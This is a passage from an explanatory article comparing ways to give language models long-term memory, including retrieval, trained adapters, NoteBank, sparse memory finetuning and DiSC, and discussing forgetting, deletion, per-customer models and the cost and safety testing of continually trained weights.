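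∞Bench is more informative. Retrieval beat the adapters by 8 to 13 points, and adding merged adapters to the retrieved passages changed the score by less than a point. For texts of this length, a plain search program was about as good as anything else in the comparison. The one better result came from merged adapters with the full prompt on the larger model, which scored two points higher on 20 documents.

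A method that rereads selected parts of the text has more evidence behind it. *Preview-Guided Memory* (2026) tested this method with a 7-billion-weight model on all 503 LongBench-v2 questions. The method scored 34.79%, compared with 29.03% for MemAgent, which keeps a running summary as it reads.

### Thirty questions about one story

Back and colleagues timed Llama 3.1 8B as it answered 30 questions in a row about one NarrativeQA story. The full prompt took the longest because the model read the whole story again for every question. With all the chunk adapters in the chip's memory, the split system took less total time than the full prompt, even though it merged three adapters for each question. Loading the adapters from disk each time was considerably slower. The ranking also depended on the attention routine. Without a fast one, the model with one adapter took about twice as long to answer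 as the model without an adapter, although both received only the question. With the fast routine, the model with the adapter was faster.

These times leave out the training, which used 8,000 examples for one adapter. If each example had 35 tokens, like the question-answer pairs in the format test, training processed 280,000 tokens forward and backward. That is about as much computation as reading a 15,000-token story 37 times, more than the 30 readings the adapter replaced. Training eight chunk adapters took as much computation as 180 readings. Writing the questions would add to both figures.

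A stored KV cache would also make the full prompt much faster to process. *Real Long-Term Memory for AI* (2026) found that, with Google's Gemma 4 models, reusing saved caches was 2.8 to 4.3 times faster than recomputing them and used 8.8 to 12.3 times less energy. As with cartridges, caching raises the number of questions needed before training is worthwhile.

### NoteBank: saving the text and rereading it

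A memory for long texts can also store the words themselves. Schmidhuber (2026), in *History Replays Itself*, introduces NoteBank, which adds such a store to recurrent models. These models read one token at a time and update a state of fixed size, so a fact from early in a long text has to survive every later update. NoteBank removes that burden from the state in three steps:

1. While the model reads, the software saves selected pieces of text, before anyone has asked a question. The model's own internal vectors decide what to save and serve as addresses.
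2. When a question arrives, the software matches it against those addresses.
3. The model reads the matching pieces again as ordinary input, so their content is fresh in its state when it answers.

NoteBank needs no training and no separate search model. On six RULER retrieval tasks with one million tokens of text, it raised the average accuracy of Gated DeltaNet, one of the fixed-memory designs that Tandon and colleagues compared with TTT-E2E, from 1.7% to 70.3%. Accuracy did not decline significantly between 4,000 and one million tokens, so the remaining errors probably have little to do with length. NoteBank added at most 0.025% to the model's arithmetic and used about 1/2,600 as much memory as the KV cache of a transformer of the same size. Schmidhuber also reports gains on question-answering benchmarks with models of up to about 9 billion weights.

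This is close to the untested idea of pairing TTT-E2E with a search program. But NoteBank must predict which passages will matter, and any it doesn't save are lost, just like details that an adapter failed to learn.

An agent that saves everything doesn't have to guess what to keep. In *Forget Freely, Grep Later* (Yang, Shi and Zhao, 2026), an agent writes its entire history to a plain text file and searches it with grep, a program that finds lines matching a pattern. A Qwen3.5-9B model trained to work this way answered 95% to 97% of the questions correctly on ContextBench, a test of long-stream recall, while methods that discarded or summarized the history reached at most 21%. Pattern search works only when the model can guess which words to look for, which is harder for a detail like the mill in Anna's story than for an order number.

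Selecting passages can work better than reading the full input. On chat histories of about 110,000 tokens, *Compare Before You Pack* (2026) found that a 27-billion-parameter model answered 9.8 percentage points more questions correctly from a few chosen passages than from the full history, using 1/170 as many tokens. Systems that used tens of millions of tokens to condense the histories beforehand did worse than simply ranking the original passages, partly because they dropped exact dates and phrasing.

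### Quoting, correcting and answering without a lookup

An adapter can't reliably quote its source. *Beyond the Parameter Monolith* (2026) stored text as learned numbers and tested how much of it could be recovered. The system recovered 75% of 186,031 tokens, but it reproduced only one of the 2,910 blocks, which averaged 64 tokens, without an error. A lawyer who needs the exact wording of a clause can't rely on that, but a model with the passage in its prompt can copy the wording.

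Citing a source requires a record of where a fact came from, and an adapter keeps none. If each document has its own adapter, the software can identify the document but not the page, and after adapters are merged it can't identify the document either. A text store can keep the location next to each finding. *DocAtlas* (2026), a system for reading long documents, saves each note with the page evidence behind it so that later answers can cite it. Learned memory can still help if the text is kept alongside it. *REMORY* (Zhu, 2026) adds a few trained vectors to a written summary of an agent's history. This improved the attribution of findings to their sources and scored close to using the full history, with 5.2% of the input positions.

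Correcting a single fact is easier in a text store than in an adapter. In a text store, somebody changes or deletes a line, and the next search uses the updated text. Zhang and Wang's system can also keep both versions, by noting that a user preferred one thing until a certain date and another since. An adapter has no separate entry for each fact, so the reliable way to remove one is to train a new adapter without it. Deleting everything from one document is easier if that document has its own adapter, since the software only has to stop loading that adapter. Artzi (2026), in *updates 20260713*, describes a design called MemSinks that builds deletion into the original training. Each training example activates its own small subset of special parameters, and switching these off removes the example.

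Combining text notes with an adapter makes corrections harder, because the adapter still contains the old fact after the note has changed. Condensed notes can also save fewer tokens than they appear to. *When Evidence Changes* (2026) compared repairing such notes with rereading the sources after a document changed. The notes used fewer tokens partly because some content was missing from them, either because the model's output was cut off or because the software couldn't parse it.

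The full prompt still has the advantage in combining evidence from distant pages, if the model can use a text that long. Retrieval can combine this evidence only if the search finds every piece.

Unlike retrieval or a long prompt, an adapter lets the model answer without looking anything up. It works when the question contains nothing a search program could match, and when there is no room in the prompt or no time to search. In the main comparison, one adapter doubled Llama's NarrativeQA score compared with giving the model only the question. An adapter that covers the whole text also needs no router, which is one reason the single adapter beat the split adapters there.

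### Training a model to use its notes

The direct comparisons used models with at most 8 billion weights, and larger models use long prompts better. The closest test involving current large models, Engram's *Learning in a world of notes* (2026), uses training for a different purpose. Engram gave models a fixed set of good notes and used reinforcement learning to teach them which notes to read and when to check the original sources. Accuracy rose by 7 to 20 percentage points, and the trained models beat frontier models that had the same notes.

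Here the weights encode how to use the notes, and the facts stay in text that anyone can quote or edit. Engram reports that the gains lasted after the notes changed, whereas an adapter that had stored the notes' content would have been out of date.

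## Keeping changed weights: forgetting, personal models and safety

Most test-time training methods put the original weights back before the next text. Ouyang and colleagues do this after every test item and TTT-E2E after every document, so any harm from the updates ends there, along with anything the model learned. Let W₀ stand for the released weights and Δ(W, d) for the change that training on document d makes to weights W. With a reset, the model that answers questions about document n has the weights

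Wₙ = W₀ + Δ(W₀, dₙ)

If the model keeps its changes, it has

Wₙ = Wₙ₋₁ + Δ(Wₙ₋₁, dₙ)

and every earlier document has shaped it. An assistant that improves over a year of work with one person would need something like this. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang* compares current models to people with anterograde amnesia, who can't form new memories, because whatever a model learns in context vanishes when the conversation ends.

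Cartridges and RoDeL train a separate memory for each document, always from the same starting point. These memories interfere with each other only when the system loads several at once, but it has to pick the right one for each question. A single set of weights that keeps changing doesn't require this selection, but each update can damage what earlier updates stored.

### Why a new document damages an old one

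TTT-E2E's pretraining aligns the gradients of successive passages, so that learning from one helps with the next. Nothing aligns the gradients of two unrelated documents. If they point in opposite directions, a step on the new document raises the loss on the old one. The old document is no longer in the training data, so no later step brings that loss back down. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting.

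Forgetting can happen even when the model has enough capacity to store every fact. Suppose a model has two weights, both starting at 0. Fact A requires w₁ + w₂ = 2, and fact B requires w₁ = 3. Training on A moves both weights equally, to 1 and 1. Training on B then moves only w₁, to 3, so the sum becomes 4 and the model no longer satisfies A. Training on A and B together would have found the weights 3 and −1, which satisfy both.

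The usual remedy for forgetting, called replay, mixes old data into each update. Shepard's cartridges needed half of the old data to stay about as good as newly trained ones. The amount to replay grows as the model learns more, and the company has to keep the old text, which may be private.

### Changing a few slots in a large memory

An update to an ordinary MLP can affect any later input, because every weight is used to process every token. A LoRA adapter also adds its correction to every token. *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues, 2025) uses a model with one layer in which each token uses only a tiny fraction of the weights.

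The model has 1.3 billion weights and 22 layers. In layer 12, a memory layer replaces the MLP. It has a million slots, each with a key and a value of 1,024 numbers. The layer turns each token's vector into queries, finds the 32 best-matching keys for each of four heads, and returns a weighted average of their values. This works like attention, except that the keys and values are trained weights instead of vectors computed from the prompt.

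Updating every slot that a new fact touches still causes a lot of forgetting, because some slots help with grammar or general knowledge. Lin and colleagues therefore borrow TF-IDF, a formula that search engines use to find words typical of one document. For slot i, the score is

score(i) = (share of this batch's lookups that go to i) × log( (B + 1) / (bᵢ + 1) )

Here B is the number of batches of ordinary web text, 1,000 in this case, and bᵢ is the number of those batches that use slot i. A slot that gets 1% of the lookups but is used in all 1,000 batches scores 0.01 × log(1) = 0, while a slot that gets only 0.1% but is used in nine batches scores about 0.0046. Training updates only the values of the highest-scoring slots.

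In their main test, Lin and colleagues fed the model 1,000 trivia facts one after another, each as a batch of paraphrases. They then measured F1 on NaturalQuestions, a set of general-knowledge questions unrelated to the new facts. The score fell by 89% after fine-tuning all the weights, by 71% with LoRA and by 11% with sparse updates, which changed 500 slots per step. With sparse updates, the model learned at least as many of the new facts as with the other two methods.

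These percentages describe a model that knew little to begin with. In runs where the training steps were too small to teach anything, its F1 on NaturalQuestions was only about 0.14, so an 89% drop is a loss of about 0.12. Lin and colleagues also used a different optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes) for the sparse updates than for the other methods, choosing the best one for each. Extra runs with plain gradient descent show the trade-off for the other two methods:

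| Training | New facts, F1 | NaturalQuestions, F1 | Loss on maths problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps too small to teach anything | 0.36 | 0.14 | 1.5 |
| LoRA, largest steps that worked | 0.58 | 0.09 | 2.2 |
| All weights, largest steps that worked | 0.65 | 0.01 | 3.5 |

Sparse updates with plain gradient descent scored above 0.7 on the new facts and kept the maths loss below 1.5. They also caused less forgetting when all three methods used the same optimizer, so the optimizer doesn't explain the whole difference.

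To see where a fact is stored, Lin and colleagues also compared the slots the model used for a question with those it used for every paraphrase of the matching fact, and typically found 100 to 500 in common. The model needed far fewer to answer. Changing 25 slots was enough to teach it that the cat in the sitcom *Rising Damp* is called Vienna. Those slots contain 25,600 numbers, about as many as the phone-book adapters used for each entry.

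The method works only if the question reaches a slot that training changed. That seems likely for a paraphrase, but Lin and colleagues did not test reversed questions, which might lead to other slots. They acknowledge that retrieval is the natural tool for learning facts today. They hope that sparse updates will eventually help agents learn from experience in tasks such as coding, where it is hard to know what to retrieve.

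Few existing models have memory layers, so *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (Goyal, Kanchi and colleagues, 2026) added them to Qwen-2.5-0.5B, a small model that had already been trained. Replacing the MLPs in three layers damaged the model, and the new layers were then trained on general conversations to repair it. After that, sparse updates taught it new facts within a few hundred steps. Fine-tuning all the weights taught it less in that time and made it worse at maths. The paper also tried choosing which slots to update by how much more a batch used them than ordinary text did, measured with the KL divergence. This reduced forgetting on one of two sets of facts and increased it on the other. The paper is weak evidence because it reports these results mainly as curves and gives conflicting descriptions of its training data.

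### Protecting instruction-following, maths and code

Lin and colleagues tested a long series of updates on a base model, which has no instruction training to lose. The models people use have also gone through post-training, which teaches them to follow instructions, reason and write code. Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026) found that these skills suffer most when a model trains on new documents (*Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*).

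Researchers fine-tuned four models on 5,000 invented news articles that contradict what the models know. Fine-tuning cut Qwen-2.5-7B's maths score from 49.9 to 24.5, slightly below the 27.4 it scored before post-training. Scores for general knowledge and broad reasoning changed much less. Across seven tests, the more post-training had improved a score, the more fine-tuning lowered it. The correlation was between 0.83 and 0.98 for three of the models and 0.56 for Qwen3-8B. Fine-tuning even improved Qwen3-8B on a reasoning test where post-training had lowered its score. The updates seem to push a model back towards its state before post-training.

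Their remedy is a form of context distillation called DiSC, short for Distillation via Split Contexts. Cartridges needs a model to write questions and answers first, whereas DiSC uses the document's own sentences:

1. The software picks several sentences from the document.
2. A frozen copy of the original model reads the whole document and gives its probabilities for each word of those sentences.
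3. The model in training sees each chosen sentence without the text before it and gives its own probabilities.
4. Training reduces the KL divergence between the two.

Suppose an article says early on that Marco Vega will succeed the mayor, Ana Ruiz, and a later sentence begins "Ruiz's successor, Marco Vega". The frozen copy has the earlier part in its context, so it gives "Marco" a high probability after "successor". The model in training is given only the later sentence and assigns "Marco" a low probability, so to match the frozen copy it has to store the fact in its weights. The software puts the chosen sentences side by side and blocks attention between them, so the whole calculation takes one pass through each model.

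This loss is poorly suited to learning exact details. If an account number appears only once, the frozen copy can't predict it either, so the two sets of probabilities already agree. DiSC should therefore learn little about any fact that the rest of the document doesn't depend on. The tests used multiple-choice questions, which would hide part of this weakness.

The table gives the scores of Qwen-2.5-7B after one pass over the news articles. Instruction-following here means obeying checkable rules, such as a word limit. The last three rows use the training settings that taught the most while lowering instruction-following, maths and code by no more than about five points each:

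| | Questions on the articles | Instruction-following | Maths | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 15.5 | 80.7 | 49.9 | 78.7 |
| Fine-tuning, settings that taught the most | 40.9 | 65.8 | 24.5 | 69.5 |
| LoRA | 35.6 | 75.9 | 43.5 | 78.7 |
| Fine-tuning, limited damage | 36.3 | 76.7 | 45.2 | 81.7 |
| Older context distillation, limited damage | 32.1 | 79.4 | 49.2 | 82.3 |
| DiSC, limited damage | 44.2 | 77.7 | 44.3 | 76.2 |

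DiSC learned the most, but much of the damage in the second row came from aggressive fine-tuning settings. Gentler fine-tuning did about as little harm to instruction-following and maths as DiSC, and none to code. The fair comparison is therefore between gentler fine-tuning at 36.3 and DiSC at 44.2, a gain of about 8 points. Among the settings with limited damage, DiSC learned the most for all four models, and it also did so on a second collection, of biomedical documents. For the smallest model, its lead on the news articles was less than a point.

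The reason for DiSC's success is still unclear. Padmanabhan and colleagues expected forgetting to depend on how far training moves a model's output probabilities, but when they measured this shift on the training documents, its correlation with forgetting ranged from −0.55 to +0.54. They also treated each collection as a single update, so nobody knows whether the maths score would drop another five points with the next one. A useful experiment would combine DiSC with sparse memory over one long series of updates.

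### Companies that train on a customer's own material

Some of the same researchers are now trying to sell this. Jessy Lin, lead author of the sparse memory work, and Sabri Eyuboglu of Cartridges are among the founders of Engram. Engram (2026) announced its launch on June 23 with $98 million in funding and Microsoft, Notion and Harvey, a maker of legal AI, as early partners.

In *Memory and Continual Learning*, a podcast from Sequoia Capital, an Engram investor, Lin and chief executive Dan Biderman describe a future in which everyone has a model that is always training. For now, Engram trains one model per team on the team's documents and conversations, mostly as adapters. This requires access to the weights, so open models are the easiest to use. According to AI Engineer's *Enterprise AI memory and agent infrastructure*, Engram's first product is an interface for building agents in large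 shared workspaces, and the Microsoft project is still a pilot.

The figures for token savings come from people with a stake in the company. Cheng (2026) claims in *Engram*, published by the investor Kleiner Perkins, that the company's models match or beat frontier systems with as little as 1% to 10% of the tokens. On the podcast, Biderman spoke of a hundredfold reduction but gave an example in which 100 tokens replace 100,000, which is a thousandfold reduction. Token counts also overstate the money saved, since Anthropic charges much less for cached input than for new input.

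Biderman also put the KV cache of a Wikipedia article about Taylor Swift at around 80 GB for a 70-billion-weight Llama model. Llama 3 70B stores about 320 KiB per token, so 80 GB would hold roughly 240,000 tokens, far more than one article. The 80 GB figure fits an older design in which query heads don't share keys and values.

Engram's published measurements support a narrower claim, because its experiment with notes left the facts in text. AI Engineer describes similar work with Harvey that combines trained weights with structured notes and document search. Biderman acknowledged on the podcast that facts that change often are hard to store in weights, and said that how to divide information between weights and external storage is an unsolved problem.

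First Person Labs wants to personalize AI further than existing assistants do. In *A Startup Emerges From Stealth With Highly Personalized AI*, Hornstein contrasts the company with ChatGPT, which remembers details about its users, and Claude Code, which takes notes on their preferences and feedback. The company could also pursue this aim with better notes, so the aim isn't evidence that it trains weights for each user.

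### Deleting and inspecting a memory

People can inspect text notes, which matters a great deal in legal work. Harvey's *Memory Is Here* describes memories that users can view and correct, and that the assistant cites like sources when they shape an answer. An adapter trained on the same preferences might follow them just as well, but it would contain no written entry for a lawyer to check or delete.

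People already have little insight into how software represents them and little power to correct it, according to a workshop report from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026). Storing that information in a model's weights makes it even harder to inspect or correct. A company can query the model about a customer, but the reversal curse shows that a model can store a fact and still fail to give it in answer to a particular question. Its failure to do so is therefore poor evidence that the fact is gone.

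Deleting a customer's whole memory is easy if that customer has a separate adapter. Deleting one conversation from it is much harder, because every later update started from weights that the conversation had already changed. If an assistant trains every night for a year and the customer then wants the conversation from day 100 removed, the reliable method is to go back to the weights from day 99 and repeat the other 265 updates. This requires the saved weights and the text of all later conversations, so the company can't discard the text after training. With sparse updates, the company can at least tell which slots each fact changed, but later facts may have changed the same slots, and Lin and colleagues didn't test deletion.

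Sharing a model across a team can also make it harder to control who sees confidential documents. A document store can check a person's permissions before it returns a passage. But if the team's adapter has been trained on a confidential salary review, everyone who uses the adapter might be able to extract the review's contents. Separate adapters for each level of access would help, but each document would then have to be trained into every adapter whose users may see it.

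Artzi works on the opposite design, called a limited memory language model. During its original training, the model learns to look up facts in an external knowledge base instead of storing them in its weights, which makes it easier to delete facts and trace them to their sources. The first version was brittle and hard to scale. The new version, with 360 million weights, predicts text better than a model of the same size trained on 40 times as much data.

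### A separate model for every customer

Storing a small adapter for each customer is practical. A million copies of the 9 MiB adapter described earlier take about 9 terabytes, whereas a million full copies of an 8-billion-weight model would take about 16,000 terabytes. The adapters also add little computation. A chip can multiply many customers' tokens by the same frozen matrix at once, and for the MLP matrix in the earlier example, each customer's own correction adds about 0.25% to the computation. Sparse memory takes more space. After 1,000 updates of 500 slots each, as much as half the pool could differ from the original, and storing those changes would take up to about 1 GB per customer.

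The KV cache is the larger problem. Assistants usually start with long instructions that are the same for everyone, and with shared weights one stored cache can serve all customers. An adapter on the MLPs changes the keys and values in later layers, so each customer needs a separate cache. For instructions of 10,000 tokens, each cache takes 1.2 GiB on an 8-billion-weight Llama, more than a hundred times the size of the adapter. Adapters on only the last layers would let customers share most of the cache, but in the phone-book experiments, adapters on the first half of the layers were generally better at storing facts.

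Training also requires compute that text notes mostly don't. RoDeL needed 35 seconds to write a text of 5,000 tokens into an adapter. If that takes one chip, a million customers each adding one such text a day would keep about 400 chips running continuously. Lin said on the podcast that training small models for everybody, instead of one big model, will require new infrastructure.

Training on user input can also weaken a model's safety behaviour. Developers test the weights they release, but a model that trains every night has slightly different weights each day. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang* points out that some technical alignment research assumes frozen weights. A company with a million personal models would need to test each one automatically after every update and keep an earlier version to restore if it fails. The test would have to be short, because an hour of evaluation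 for a model that trains for 35 seconds a day would multiply the computation a hundredfold.
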